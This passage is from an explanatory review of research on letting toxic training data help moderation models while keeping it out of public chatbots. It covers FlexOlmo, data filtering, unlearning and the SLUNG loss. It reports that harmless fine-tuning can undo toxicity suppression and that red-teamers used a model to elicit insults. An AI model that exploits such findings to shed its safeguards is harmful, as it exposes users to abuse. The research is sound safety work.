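# Switching Toxic Training Data On for Classifier Research and Off for the Public in Language Models

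## What it means to switch training content on and off

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, most of it from the web. Some of that writing is toxic, meaning it insults, threatens or demeans people. A team that moderates a forum needs software that recognises abuse, including slang, coded slurs and threats phrased as jokes, and examples of abuse in the training data may help a model do that. The team's employer may also want to offer the public a chatbot built on the same model, but that chatbot should not produce abuse. A switch on training content is any mechanism that lets one trained system use a given body of text in the moderators' version but not in the public one.

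*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes a language model that lets an operator include or exclude particular datasets after training. Because sensitive content can help in one context and do harm in another, the paper proposes that a developer could activate toxic content for research on toxicity classification and deactivate it in applications for a general audience. Standard practice does not allow this, because developers make a "one-time decision" about which sources to include and have little ability to remove a source's effect later. Ai2's accompanying announcement, *Introducing FlexOlmo*, calls that inclusion irreversible.

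Shi and colleagues propose the use for toxic text in one sentence of their paper and did not test it. They trained on public web text and seven other datasets: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. The Reddit posts may well contain some abuse, but the team did not separate it out, and its benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code, science, news and poetry. The Decoder's *FlexOlmo enables organizations to collaboratively train LLMs without data sharing* repeated the toxic-content example alongside a test the team did run, in which it switched off news.

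### What a model takes from its training text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in the text. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers inside the network that hold everything the model has learned. The public model at the base of FlexOlmo has 7 billion weights, and Shi and colleagues trained it on 1 trillion tokens.

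Next-token loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a passage of T tokens it is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

the average, over all positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Perplexity is e raised to the power L. It can be read as the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is in effect choosing. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, measured a perplexity of 21.7 on Wikipedia text for GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, give 3.08 for the same model because they report the logarithm, which is the loss itself.

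A language model uses the same next-token probabilities to score text and to write it, which makes toxic text awkward to handle. A low loss on abusive posts means that the model gives a high probability to the next abusive word. This is useful for a classifier, but it also leads the model to produce abuse when it writes.

After pretraining, developers use post-training to make the model follow instructions and rules, such as a rule against writing slurs. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Developers use it in post-training, and anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model further. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a variant that takes less compute because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged.

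### Three meanings of "off"

When a developer says that toxic content is off, the model may have *never learned* it, because the developer filtered it out before pretraining. The evidence on how well this lasts comes from biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 6.9 billion parameters trained from scratch on data without dual-use biology text, then fine-tuned to teach them the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, whereas existing safeguards added after pretraining have struggled to survive more than a few dozen steps. The filtered models could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt. Filtering may not last as well for abuse, because an insult takes far less specialised knowledge than a laboratory technique, and a filtered model keeps the ordinary words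 from which people build insults.

The content may instead be *removed*. The model learns the toxic text, but in parameters that the operator can take out before serving the public version. Shi and colleagues require in their design that removing a dataset's module, meaning the separable group of parameters that its owner trained on it, must guarantee complete removal of that data. The guarantee fails if training on the toxic text also updated parameters outside the module, because some of the text's influence remains in them.

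The content may instead be *suppressed*. The model's weights still hold the toxic text it learned, but the text is kept out of its answers by refusal training, an instruction the developer adds to every conversation, or a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that such methods make unwanted output less likely but don't guarantee that the model can never produce it. (They use "removal" more broadly, for any method that rids the parameters of a document's influence, including retraining without the document.) The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes suppression from removal. Suppression blocks an output but leaves the data's influence potentially recoverable, so a refusal alone does not establish removal.

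### When a refusal gives way

The three conditions can look identical from the outside. Suppose a chatbot declines to write a slur but completes one after a little fine-tuning on harmless text. The fine-tuning data contained no slurs, so the model must already have had the ability, and its earlier refusal was suppression.

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, ran an experiment close to this one. They took small open models that Google, Meta and Microsoft had already post-trained and fine-tuned each with LoRA, for a single pass, on Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content. They then gave every model 2,400 prompts, 1,000 of them chosen for severe toxicity, and counted an output as toxic when a hate-speech classifier scored it above 0.5. For four of the models they also had the version from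 before post-training:

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training | After fine-tuning on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |

In Gemma-2-2B, harmless fine-tuning undid nearly all of the reduction in toxicity from post-training. The older Gemma-2B ended up more toxic than it was before post-training, so fine-tuning must have changed its behavior in some way beyond uncovering what post-training had suppressed. Hawkins and colleagues found no credible change in Llama-2-7B, but this doesn't show that the toxic content was gone. Post-training had left that model with the highest toxicity rate of the group, so there was less suppression to lose, and one mild round of fine-tuning is a weak test anyway.

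Measurements inside the network also suggest that post-training can suppress a model's ability to write toxic text without removing it. Lee and colleagues reduced the toxicity of GPT-2 medium with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of post-training in which the model learns from pairs of texts to favour one, here the non-toxic one. The average toxicity score on provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the parameters barely changed, including a set of vectors that raise the probability of toxic words when they activate. The ability to write toxic text was "not removed, but rather bypassed", and Lee and colleagues could restore it with a simple intervention. Yang and colleagues later corrected part of this account. Across four models, they found that the neurons most closely tied to toxic words explained only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction, and the rest came from small shifts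 spread over the whole network. They also found the weights almost unchanged, so their correction affects the explanation of how the suppression works, but not the conclusion that the ability was suppressed.

Deleting weights, by contrast, seems to make harmful behaviour harder to revive. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) compares ordinary post-trained models with copies from which the researchers had pruned the weights responsible for harmful responses, after fine-tuning both on the same Dolly data. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.300 unpruned and 0.036 pruned. The gap was much narrower for Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 0.224 and 0.153. This suggests that finding the right weights after training is unreliable. The prompts asked for many kinds of harmful help, so the figures apply to toxic text only by analogy.

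In a relearning test, researchers fine-tune a model to see whether a missing ability returns. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) states that a perfectly unlearned model should not recover the forgotten content when fine-tuned on harmless data.

Counting refusals is a poor way to test whether toxic content is off, because a model can comply with a nasty request in civil language. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on Dolly raised both the average and the maximum toxicity of a Mistral model's answers, while a Llama model came to fulfil more harmful requests with little change in average toxicity. Similarly, Hawkins and colleagues found that a public variant of Gemma-2-2B, which its maker had altered to stop it refusing, produced toxic content in only 0.8% of its outputs.

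### The goal, stated formally

Suppose a developer has n datasets, D₁ to Dₙ, where D₁ is general text that every version of the model may use. A profile S lists the datasets that one version may use. If D₂ is the toxic text, the moderation team has the profile {1, 2} and the public chatbot has {1}. The datasets in S are the retain data and the others are the forget data. M(S) is the model that the operator serves under profile S.

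Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, define the goal by loss: M(S) should have a low loss on the datasets in S and a high loss on those outside it. For toxic text, "high" needs an upper limit. A developer could push the loss up without end by training the model to treat abusive words as nearly impossible, and the result might well misread a victim's account of harassment or a court report that quotes a threat. The retrained reference supplies a sensible limit. It is the model R(S) that the same training procedure produces, from scratch, when it has only the datasets in S. The goal then has two parts:

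- on each dataset in S, M(S) predicts about as well as a model trained on all the data;
- on each dataset outside S, M(S) behaves as R(S) does, so that L(M(S), Dⱼ) ≈ L(R(S), Dⱼ).

Xu and colleagues define the strict version, *exact unlearning*. Training is partly random, for instance in the order of the data, so the same procedure can produce different weights. Exact unlearning requires the unlearned weights to have the same probability distribution as the retrained weights. Matching outputs on a finite list of prompts is not enough to meet this definition.

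The reference model, retrained without the forget data, can still predict some of it. Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories sorted by topic. One model, which had seen no stories about deadlines and time limits, still predicted them as well as the full-data model did after 65% of its training, because stories resemble one another. Similarly, Bogen and colleagues note that a model retrained without a particular phone number may still generate it from what it has learned about phone numbers in general. By the same reasoning, a public chatbot that matched its reference exactly could still write some abuse, so its operator might want to add suppression.

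The reference also depends on what the developer includes in D₂. Bogen and colleagues warn that a narrow selection leaves related material in the training data, while a broad one unintentionally removes a lot of other material. Toxic text has many borderline cases, such as novels with racist characters and news reports that quote slurs.

Training R(S) separately for every profile and serving each group of users its own model meets the goal by construction, because the public model is never trained on the toxic text. Bogen and colleagues report that researchers often call retraining from scratch the "gold standard" of unlearning, and Roland and colleagues use the same phrase for serving separately trained models to different users.

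Training a separate model for each profile means that N profiles need N training runs and N models to deploy. For the moderation team and the public chatbot alone, N is 2, and a developer of small models might accept the extra training. But each further optional dataset doubles the number of possible profiles, so with seven, as in FlexOlmo, there are 128. Shi and colleagues needed three days on 512 H100 processors to pretrain their public model. At that size, 128 runs would occupy the same machines for more than a year, and the largest commercial models take far more computation to train. Roland and colleagues therefore define the problem so that all the versions M(S) together may use no more computation than one training run on all the data.

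## What toxic training text is good for and what harm it does

A switch for toxic text is worthwhile only if researchers gain something from the text that they couldn't get more easily another way, and if the public model is better without it. Researchers might gain in three ways. A model trained on a lot of abuse may form better internal features for it, which would help a toxicity classifier built on the model. A model that can generate abuse can produce labelled examples for training other classifiers. And some researchers study abuse itself, including how language models come to generate it.

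Most of the measurements date from 2021 to 2023 and come from now-obsolete models, so they are best treated as historical evidence. Two papers from 2025 revisit the central comparison with better controls.

### How researchers measure toxic output and recognition

A common test of toxic output is RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages. A researcher has the model continue each opening 25 times, writing 20 tokens each time. A toxicity classifier then scores each continuation from 0 to 1. The usual classifier is Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit trained on human ratings of forum comments.

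Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, describe two ways to summarise the scores. If s(i, k) is the score of the k-th continuation of prompt i, and there are N prompts, then:

- expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₖ s(i, k);
- probability of toxicity = the share of prompts for which maxₖ s(i, k) is above 0.5.

Both figures depend on the worst of 25 attempts, so they are much higher than how often a user would see toxic text in a single answer. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, drew only one continuation per prompt from the smallest version of GPT-2. About 4.2% of its continuations of non-toxic prompts scored 0.5 or more. If every prompt carried that risk, 25 attempts would produce at least one toxic continuation for about 66% of prompts. The figure Welbl and colleagues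 quote for GPT-2 is lower, at 48%, presumably because some prompts are much riskier than others.

Researchers studying toxicity recognition often train and test classifiers on CivilComments, a set of online comments that several people each rated for toxicity. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

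### What happens when developers filter toxic text out

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured both abilities in the same models. They pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of C4, a public collection of web pages, and the Pile, a public collection that also includes books, code, academic papers and other sources. They made some versions by removing every document that Perspective scored above a chosen toxicity threshold, and one by removing the least toxic documents instead.

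They tested toxic output on the pretrained models directly, with 25 continuations per prompt. To test recognition, they first fine-tuned each model on labelled examples and then measured its AUC on held-out examples from the same dataset. Social Bias Frames covers offensive stereotypes, ToxiGen covers subtle statements about minorities, and DynaHate contains hate speech designed to fool classifiers. The results for C4 include:

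| Documents removed | Non-toxic prompts with a toxic continuation | AUC on Social Bias Frames | AUC on ToxiGen | AUC on DynaHate, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic 8% | 49.6% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 85.7 |
| None | 41.8% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 84.2 |
| Score above 0.7 (14%) | 34.8% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 82.8 |
| Score above 0.5 (24%) | 30.0% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 81.9 |
| Score above 0.3 (39%) | 19.8% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 75.6 |

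The strictest filter more than halved toxic output, but about one in five non-toxic prompts still led to a toxic continuation. The model trained on the filtered data is close to a retrained reference for toxic text, so its result gives some idea of how much abuse would remain after a perfect off switch.

The loss in toxicity recognition depended heavily on the test. The strictest filter lowered the AUC by 0.9 points on ToxiGen but by 8.6 points on DynaHate, and most of the DynaHate loss came between the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3. A developer who stopped at 0.5 would have got more than half of the reduction in toxic output and lost 2.3 points on DynaHate. On the Pile, the strictest filter lowered the DynaHate AUC by only 2.8 points, but it also reduced toxic output by less, from 44.4% to 31.4%.

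Small differences in these figures may be due to chance. Longpre and colleagues give two sets of scores for the model trained on all of C4, and its AUC on Social Bias Frames is 91.2 in one and 93.1 in the other. They advise developers who want a good classifier to remove the least toxic text. The model they trained that way beat both sets of scores on every recognition test, but its lead on Social Bias Frames was 2.0 points over one set and 0.1 over the other.

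The filtered models also had less text to learn from, which could explain part of their weaker recognition, but probably not all of it. When Longpre and colleagues removed 54% of C4 for low quality instead of toxicity, recognition improved by 1.8%. The quality filter also slightly increased toxic output, so how much abuse a model writes doesn't depend only on the amount of toxic text in its training data.

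Two years earlier, researchers at DeepMind had found a smaller loss in toxicity detection from filtering. Welbl and colleagues trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on unfiltered and filtered versions of C4, one of which kept only 22% of the documents. They then trained a simple toxicity classifier on each model's internal representations. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of toxic texts it catches with the share of flagged texts that are toxic, was 0.78 on the unfiltered model and 0.73 on the most heavily filtered one.

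Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, tested how well Gopher, a family of models with up to 280 billion parameters, recognises toxic comments. They put 20 labelled comments in the prompt and asked the model to classify another. The largest model reached an AUC of about 76% on CivilComments, while the smallest did no better than guessing. Larger models also wrote more toxic text when the prompt was toxic. Both abilities therefore grew with model size, but they did not vary the toxic text in the training data, so the results are only weak evidence of what that text contributes.

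### Better internal features, in newer experiments

Filtering changes the amount of ordinary text along with the amount of toxic text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by keeping the amount of clean text constant. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on about 20 billion tokens from C4 plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan text made up as much as 25% of the data. Recognition of toxic text on ToxiGen improved steadily as the share of 4chan text rose, but the models also wrote more toxic text.

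Li and colleagues explain the better recognition by how a network stores concepts. A network seems to represent many concepts as directions in the space of its internal activations. It usually has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i,

where each v is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the concept's direction is at right angles to every other, and 1 means that it coincides with another or points exactly the opposite way. If a model has rarely seen toxic text, its direction for toxicity may overlap with directions for unrelated concepts, which makes toxicity harder to detect cleanly.

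Li and colleagues first tried the idea on a toy network that had to fit 12 features into 4 dimensions. Some overlap is unavoidable in so few dimensions, and even the best arrangement has an average entanglement of √((12 − 4)/(11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43. When one group of features was rare in the training data, those features were more entangled than the rest. Their entanglement fell towards the average as the researchers added more examples of them.

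Li and colleagues tested the idea in language models with probes, which are simple classifiers that read one part of the network's activations. They trained a probe on each attention head, a component that combines information from different positions in the text. Probes were more accurate on average in the model trained on 25% 4chan text, by between 0.7 and 1.2 percentage points, and more heads had probes that did especially well. The average gain is small for that much 4chan text, an amount Li and colleagues don't recommend. They mainly wanted to know whether developers could steer the model away from toxicity more easily afterwards.

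4chan text is also more informal and conversational than C4, so the gain could come from its style. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They continued training OLMo 1B on about 4 billion tokens. One version included Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter, and another included only the non-toxic sentences from such documents. Probes on CivilComments improved with the toxic text but not with the non-toxic sentences alone. This is the clearest evidence that the abuse itself helps recognition. Post-training then improved recognition in all the models, including the one with no added Reddit text.

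### Where the automatic scorer errs

All these measurements of toxic output rely on a scorer that makes mistakes. A Perspective score estimates the probability that a reader would call a text toxic. It does not measure severity, so a text that scores 0.9 need not be nastier than one that scores 0.6. Rae and colleagues give Perspective's AUC as 97%, but Perspective was trained on people's comments, and language model text can look quite different.

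Welbl and colleagues checked Perspective's scores against human judgement, with at least three raters for each continuation. On average, filtering and other detoxification methods did reduce the toxicity that raters perceived. But high scores became less reliable as the models became cleaner. After strong detoxification, the raters judged most of the continuations that scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Identity terms were a common cause of misleadingly high scores. Among continuations from the most heavily filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". The 20-token limit also causes errors, because it can cut a word short and leave a fragment that looks like a swear word.

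The raters also often disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, which Welbl and colleagues consider fair and similar to earlier work. People differ on sarcasm and angry political remarks, among other things.

A scorer can also miss abuse in polite language. Surana and colleagues steered GPT-2 away from toxic words as it wrote. They tested this method on ordinary prompts and on prompts from ToxiGen, whose statements express stereotypes without slurs. Perspective gave scores below 0.5 to all the continuations of ordinary prompts and to 98.5% of those from ToxiGen. The second figure may be too favourable, because Perspective could have scored politely worded stereotypes as harmless.

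The filtering experiments are also partly circular, because Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to choose which documents to remove and to score what the models wrote. A model trained on the remaining text may learn to avoid whatever Perspective flags, including harmless mentions of gay people, which would improve its score. Welbl and colleagues' human ratings suggest that the reduction in abuse is real, but its size is less certain than the percentages imply.

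### What minority groups lose

If a scorer confuses certain dialects or identities with toxicity, a filter that uses it will remove harmless text by or about those groups. Welbl and colleagues measured the effect as a rise in next-token loss. Their unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, the loss rose more for the sentences about women. It also rose more for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans. The rise was largest for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

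Filtering also widened the gap in loss between dialects. The unfiltered model already had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in African-American English and 4.77 on those in what linguists call White-aligned English. Only 0.07% of the documents in C4 are in African-American English, so the model has few examples to learn from even before filtering.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern when GPT-2 was detoxified after pretraining. One method, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it writes, raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on non-toxic tweets that mentioned minority identities. Another method had an adjustable strength. At zero, GPT-2's perplexity on African-American English was about 3 times as high as on White-aligned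 English, and at the strongest setting it was almost 400 times as high. Crowdworkers who compared the models' continuations also found that quality fell further when the prompt was in African-American English.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments that detoxification methods learn from. Annotators who don't know African-American English may mistake it for abuse. A lot of real abuse also targets minorities, so words for those groups appear often in toxic comments, and a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

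The Gopher results suggest that making models larger would not fix this alone. Rae and colleagues found higher perplexity on African-American English at every size they tested, and the gap did not close as the models grew. They also found that the largest model was biased against some groups when used as a toxicity classifier.

It is less clear whether newer models and filters repeat the pattern, because the main results from Longpre and colleagues (2023) and Wang and colleagues (2025) are averages over whole test sets and do not separate dialects or groups. Wang and colleagues did find a related side effect. Penalising a model for predicting clearly toxic Reddit sentences made it slightly worse at predicting non-toxic Reddit text, with a perplexity of 17.9, compared with 17.2 for a model that had seen only the harmless sentences.

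An off switch could have the same effect as a filter. If a developer uses Perspective to choose the toxic dataset, some harmless posts in African-American English or about gay people will end up in it. Only the moderators' version will learn from those posts, so the public chatbot may work less well for people who write such posts. This is an inference from experiments on filtering and detoxification, none of which involved a switch. It suggests that people who know these dialects and communities should check the dataset before anyone trains on it.

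### Whether a classifier needs a model that can write abuse

A classifier only has to produce a label, so a developer could pretrain a model on clean text, fine-tune a copy on labelled comments, and use that copy only for moderation. The labelled comments would be toxic, but there would be far fewer of them than in a pretraining dataset, and the public chatbot would not be trained on them.

Longpre and colleagues came close to testing this plan directly, because they fine-tuned every model on labelled examples before testing recognition. On ToxiGen and Social Bias Frames, even the most heavily filtered C4 model lost less than 2 points. For abuse that resembles the labelled examples, a filtered model fine-tuned on them seems to do nearly as well as an unfiltered one.

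Welbl and colleagues also needed a toxicity classifier for their experiments, so they fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, on CivilComments. It classified 96.8% of the held-out comments correctly. According to Longpre and colleagues, BERT's pretraining data was 76% Wikipedia and 24% books. BERT therefore reached this accuracy without pretraining on large amounts of forum text, although some books contain plenty of abuse, and accuracy can overstate how good a classifier is when most comments are harmless. By contrast, Rae and colleagues acknowledge that Gopher, with only a few labelled examples in its prompt, performed well below classifiers trained for the task.

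Clean pretraining seems to make a model worse at detecting abuse that is unfamiliar or deliberately disguised. Its score on DynaHate fell from 84.2 to 75.6 despite fine-tuning on DynaHate's own labelled examples. A moderation team that faces new slurs and coded threats might have the same difficulty, and would have few labels for them at first. Longpre and colleagues did not vary the number of labels, so a few thousand more might have closed the gap at much lower cost than a switch.

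The public chatbot may need to recognise abuse too. Rae and colleagues point out that a model may also have to judge its own writing, and that it should know toxic text well to do so. Wang and colleagues argue that a model without toxic training data is less able to recognise and respond to harmful requests. If an operator switches the toxic text off for the public, a separate classifier may have to check what users write and what the chatbot answers. Developers already use language models as classifiers of this kind, such as Llama Guard and WildGuard, which Wang and colleagues cite.

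Generating labelled examples requires a model that can write abuse, and classifier research already uses such examples. Surana and colleagues describe ToxiGen as 274,000 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups. Longpre and colleagues trained and tested classifiers on it, and every version of the C4 and Pile models reached an AUC of about 90 or more. But this shows only that a classifier can learn to sort machine-written statements from the same collection. To show that generated examples help moderators, researchers would need to add them to human-written training data and test the classifier on new posts by people.

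Even then, the generator could be small. The steering method that Surana and colleagues tested relies partly on a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on toxic comments. The method uses this model as an example of what to avoid, but fine-tuning a small model the same way would give researchers a source of abusive text without having to build a switch into a large model. A larger generator might write more varied and convincing abuse, which would be more useful for training classifiers but also more dangerous if misused.

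The case for keeping toxic text in pretraining is stronger when researchers study language models themselves. They need models trained on different amounts of abusive text to learn how a model's concept of toxicity develops, as Li and colleagues did, and a model that produces toxic text to test a detoxification method. Rae and colleagues describe another use, in which other researchers had Gopher write questions that led a chatbot version of Gopher to produce insults and discriminatory jokes. A model trained without toxic text would probably be worse at finding such questions, and a classifier could not write them.

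## Training a model to recognise toxic text without writing it

A moderation team mainly needs a model that recognises abuse. If a developer could teach a model to do that without teaching it to write abuse, moderators and the public could share one model, and there would be much less reason for a switch. Wang and colleagues propose a method for this called Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate (SLUNG). The model reads toxic text during pretraining, but training never rewards it for predicting that text.

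### How selective loss works

A classifier first scores the training text for risk. Each token xᵢ then gets a label lᵢ, which is 1 if the token is high-risk and 0 if it is low-risk. The developer leaves every token in place, so the model can still use the high-risk ones as context when it predicts what follows. Only the loss changes. For one document it is

L = −Σ [lᵢ · f(xᵢ) + (1 − lᵢ) · log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)],

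where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually came next. Low-risk tokens keep the ordinary next-token loss. For high-risk tokens, Wang and colleagues tested two choices of f:

- *Masked SLUNG* sets f to 0, so it makes no difference to the loss how well the model predicts the token.
- *Unlikelihood SLUNG* sets f to log(1 − p). With the minus sign in front, this becomes a penalty that grows as the model gives the token a higher probability.

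Welleck and colleagues introduced the second kind of loss in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019). One early use was to stop models from repeating themselves. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) describes a version that penalises words that have already appeared in the text, but never the word that actually comes next. SLUNG does penalise the next word when it is abusive, which makes the model less likely to predict that word but doesn't give it a better one to predict instead.

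### A worked example

Take the sentence "You noodlewit," he sneered, which contains an invented insult. Suppose that each word is one token, that punctuation doesn't count, and that the classifier labels only "noodlewit" as high-risk. With some invented probabilities, the losses are:

| Token | Label | Probability | Ordinary loss | Masked SLUNG | Unlikelihood SLUNG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
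| noodlewit | 1 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0 | 0.02 |
| he | 0 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| sneered | 0 | 0.04 | 3.22 | 3.22 | 3.22 |

Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient of the loss. The model computes a raw score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, the ordinary loss pushes its score up in proportion to 1 − p. For "noodlewit", p is 0.02, so the upward push is 0.98. Masked SLUNG applies no push to this score, and unlikelihood SLUNG applies a downward push of 0.02.

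The insult still affects training through the words that come after it. The model predicts "he" from its internal representation of "noodlewit" and the words before it. When it predicts "sneered", its attention heads can use the same representation of "noodlewit". Gradients from both predictions flow back into that representation. A model that represents the word as an insult can give "sneered" a higher probability than "smiled", so training favours weights that represent it this way.

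The separation is incomplete because a model reads and writes with the same weights. An update that helps it predict "sneered" could also change the probability of an insult elsewhere, and masked SLUNG has no term to correct this.

The classifier that Wang and colleagues used scores whole sentences, so all four words would probably have the same label. The model would then learn about the insult only from harmless sentences later in the same post, and an entirely abusive post would teach a masked model almost nothing. Sentence labels also cause a problem for the unlikelihood loss, because it would penalise the ordinary words in a toxic sentence. A predictable word with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the loss, over a hundred times as much as "noodlewit" does.

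### The experiment on Reddit posts

Wang and colleagues could not afford to pretrain a model from scratch. They started from a version of OLMo 1B saved shortly before the end of its training and repeated the last 1,020 steps, about 4 billion tokens, with the original settings. OLMo's developers had already filtered its training data for toxicity, so the model had been trained on little abusive text. In the repeated steps, Wang and colleagues replaced some of the documents with Reddit posts from 2023 that had failed the same filter. These posts came to about 212 million tokens, or 5% of the text in those steps.

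They sorted the Reddit sentences into three bands by toxicity score: not toxic (below 0.0001), possibly toxic, and definitely toxic (above 0.99). They then compared five models. They trained each of the four new ones three times, with different posts and a different data order each time. The last column gives perplexity on non-toxic Reddit text that was not used in training.

| Model | Not toxic (97M tokens) | Possibly toxic (81M) | Definitely toxic (34M) | Perplexity |
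|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (original OLMo 1B) | absent | absent | absent | 18.78 |
| Low-risk baseline | ordinary loss | absent | absent | 17.19 |
| Toxic baseline | ordinary loss | ordinary loss | ordinary loss | 17.41 |
| Masked SLUNG | ordinary loss | no loss | no loss | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | ordinary loss | ordinary loss | penalty | 17.91 |

Recognition of toxic text was measured by training linear probes on each model's last layer with 8,000 CivilComments examples and testing them on 2,000 others. Toxic output was measured by having each model continue 2,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts and scoring the continuations with Perspective.

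The toxic baseline wrote far more toxic text than any other model. The control wrote the least but was the worst at recognising toxicity. Both SLUNG models recognised toxicity better than the toxic baseline and wrote much less toxic text.

The most informative comparison is between masked SLUNG and the low-risk baseline. Both models learned to predict the same band of harmless sentences, but only masked SLUNG was shown the toxic sentences around them. Its recognition of toxic text improved while the baseline's did not, so the model didn't have to practise writing abuse to get better at recognising it.

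It is less clear why SLUNG also beat the toxic baseline on recognition. In an ordinary model, much of the last layer's capacity may go to predicting the next word, and masking may leave more room there for information about the text so far. Wang and colleagues did not test this. A probe also shows only that the information is present in the network, and a chatbot might not use it when answering an abusive user.

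The test of toxic output was fairly lenient. The models always chose the most probable next token, so each prompt produced a single continuation. The usual test scores the worst of 25 continuations, so a model that writes abuse once in 25 attempts could do badly on it but still do well on this one.

None of the methods harmed prediction of general text, where perplexity was 10.82 or 10.83 for all four retrained models. On non-toxic Reddit text, the unlikelihood model's perplexity was 4.5% higher than the masked model's. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty pushed the model away from even the harmless parts of Reddit's style. They had also tried penalising the possibly toxic sentences, but this made the model slightly worse, so they went back to the ordinary loss for those sentences. The two SLUNG models therefore differ in both the loss and the sentences it covers, and the experiment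 can't fully separate the two effects.

Both methods kept their advantage after a short round of post-training on 150,000 instructions and answers. In a smaller experiment with 1 billion training tokens, Wang and colleagues varied the amount of toxic Reddit text from 20 million to 320 million tokens. With more toxic data, masked SLUNG and the toxic baseline both got steadily better at recognising toxic text. Masked SLUNG also wrote somewhat more toxic text, but the increase was much smaller than the baseline's. The researchers trained each of these models only once, so small differences may be due to chance. Even so, the results don't fully support the paper's broader claim that SLUNG improves understanding without increasing generation.

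### Learning facts about people without naming them

To show that SLUNG is useful beyond toxicity, Wang and colleagues tested it on a task inspired by copyrighted text, which a model should know about but not reproduce. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on short answers about fictitious authors and labelled only the authors' names as high-risk. They then asked questions that named the authors, and counted how often each model produced a name and how often it got all the facts right.

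| Model | Answers containing a name | Answers fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, not fine-tuned | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Masked SLUNG | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 1.5% | 22.3% |

Both SLUNG models learned many of the facts and mostly used "he" or "she" where a name would have gone. Masked SLUNG avoided names almost as well as the unlikelihood version, although its training did not penalise producing them. But the SLUNG models gave about a fifth to a quarter fewer fully correct answers than the model with ordinary fine-tuning, so the separation reduced accuracy even with exact labels.

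Avoiding the labelled words could be a drawback in a moderation tool. A moderator may want the model to quote the phrase that broke the rules, but a model that avoids names even when they appear in the question might also avoid repeating a slur.

### Later evidence on separating recognition from generation

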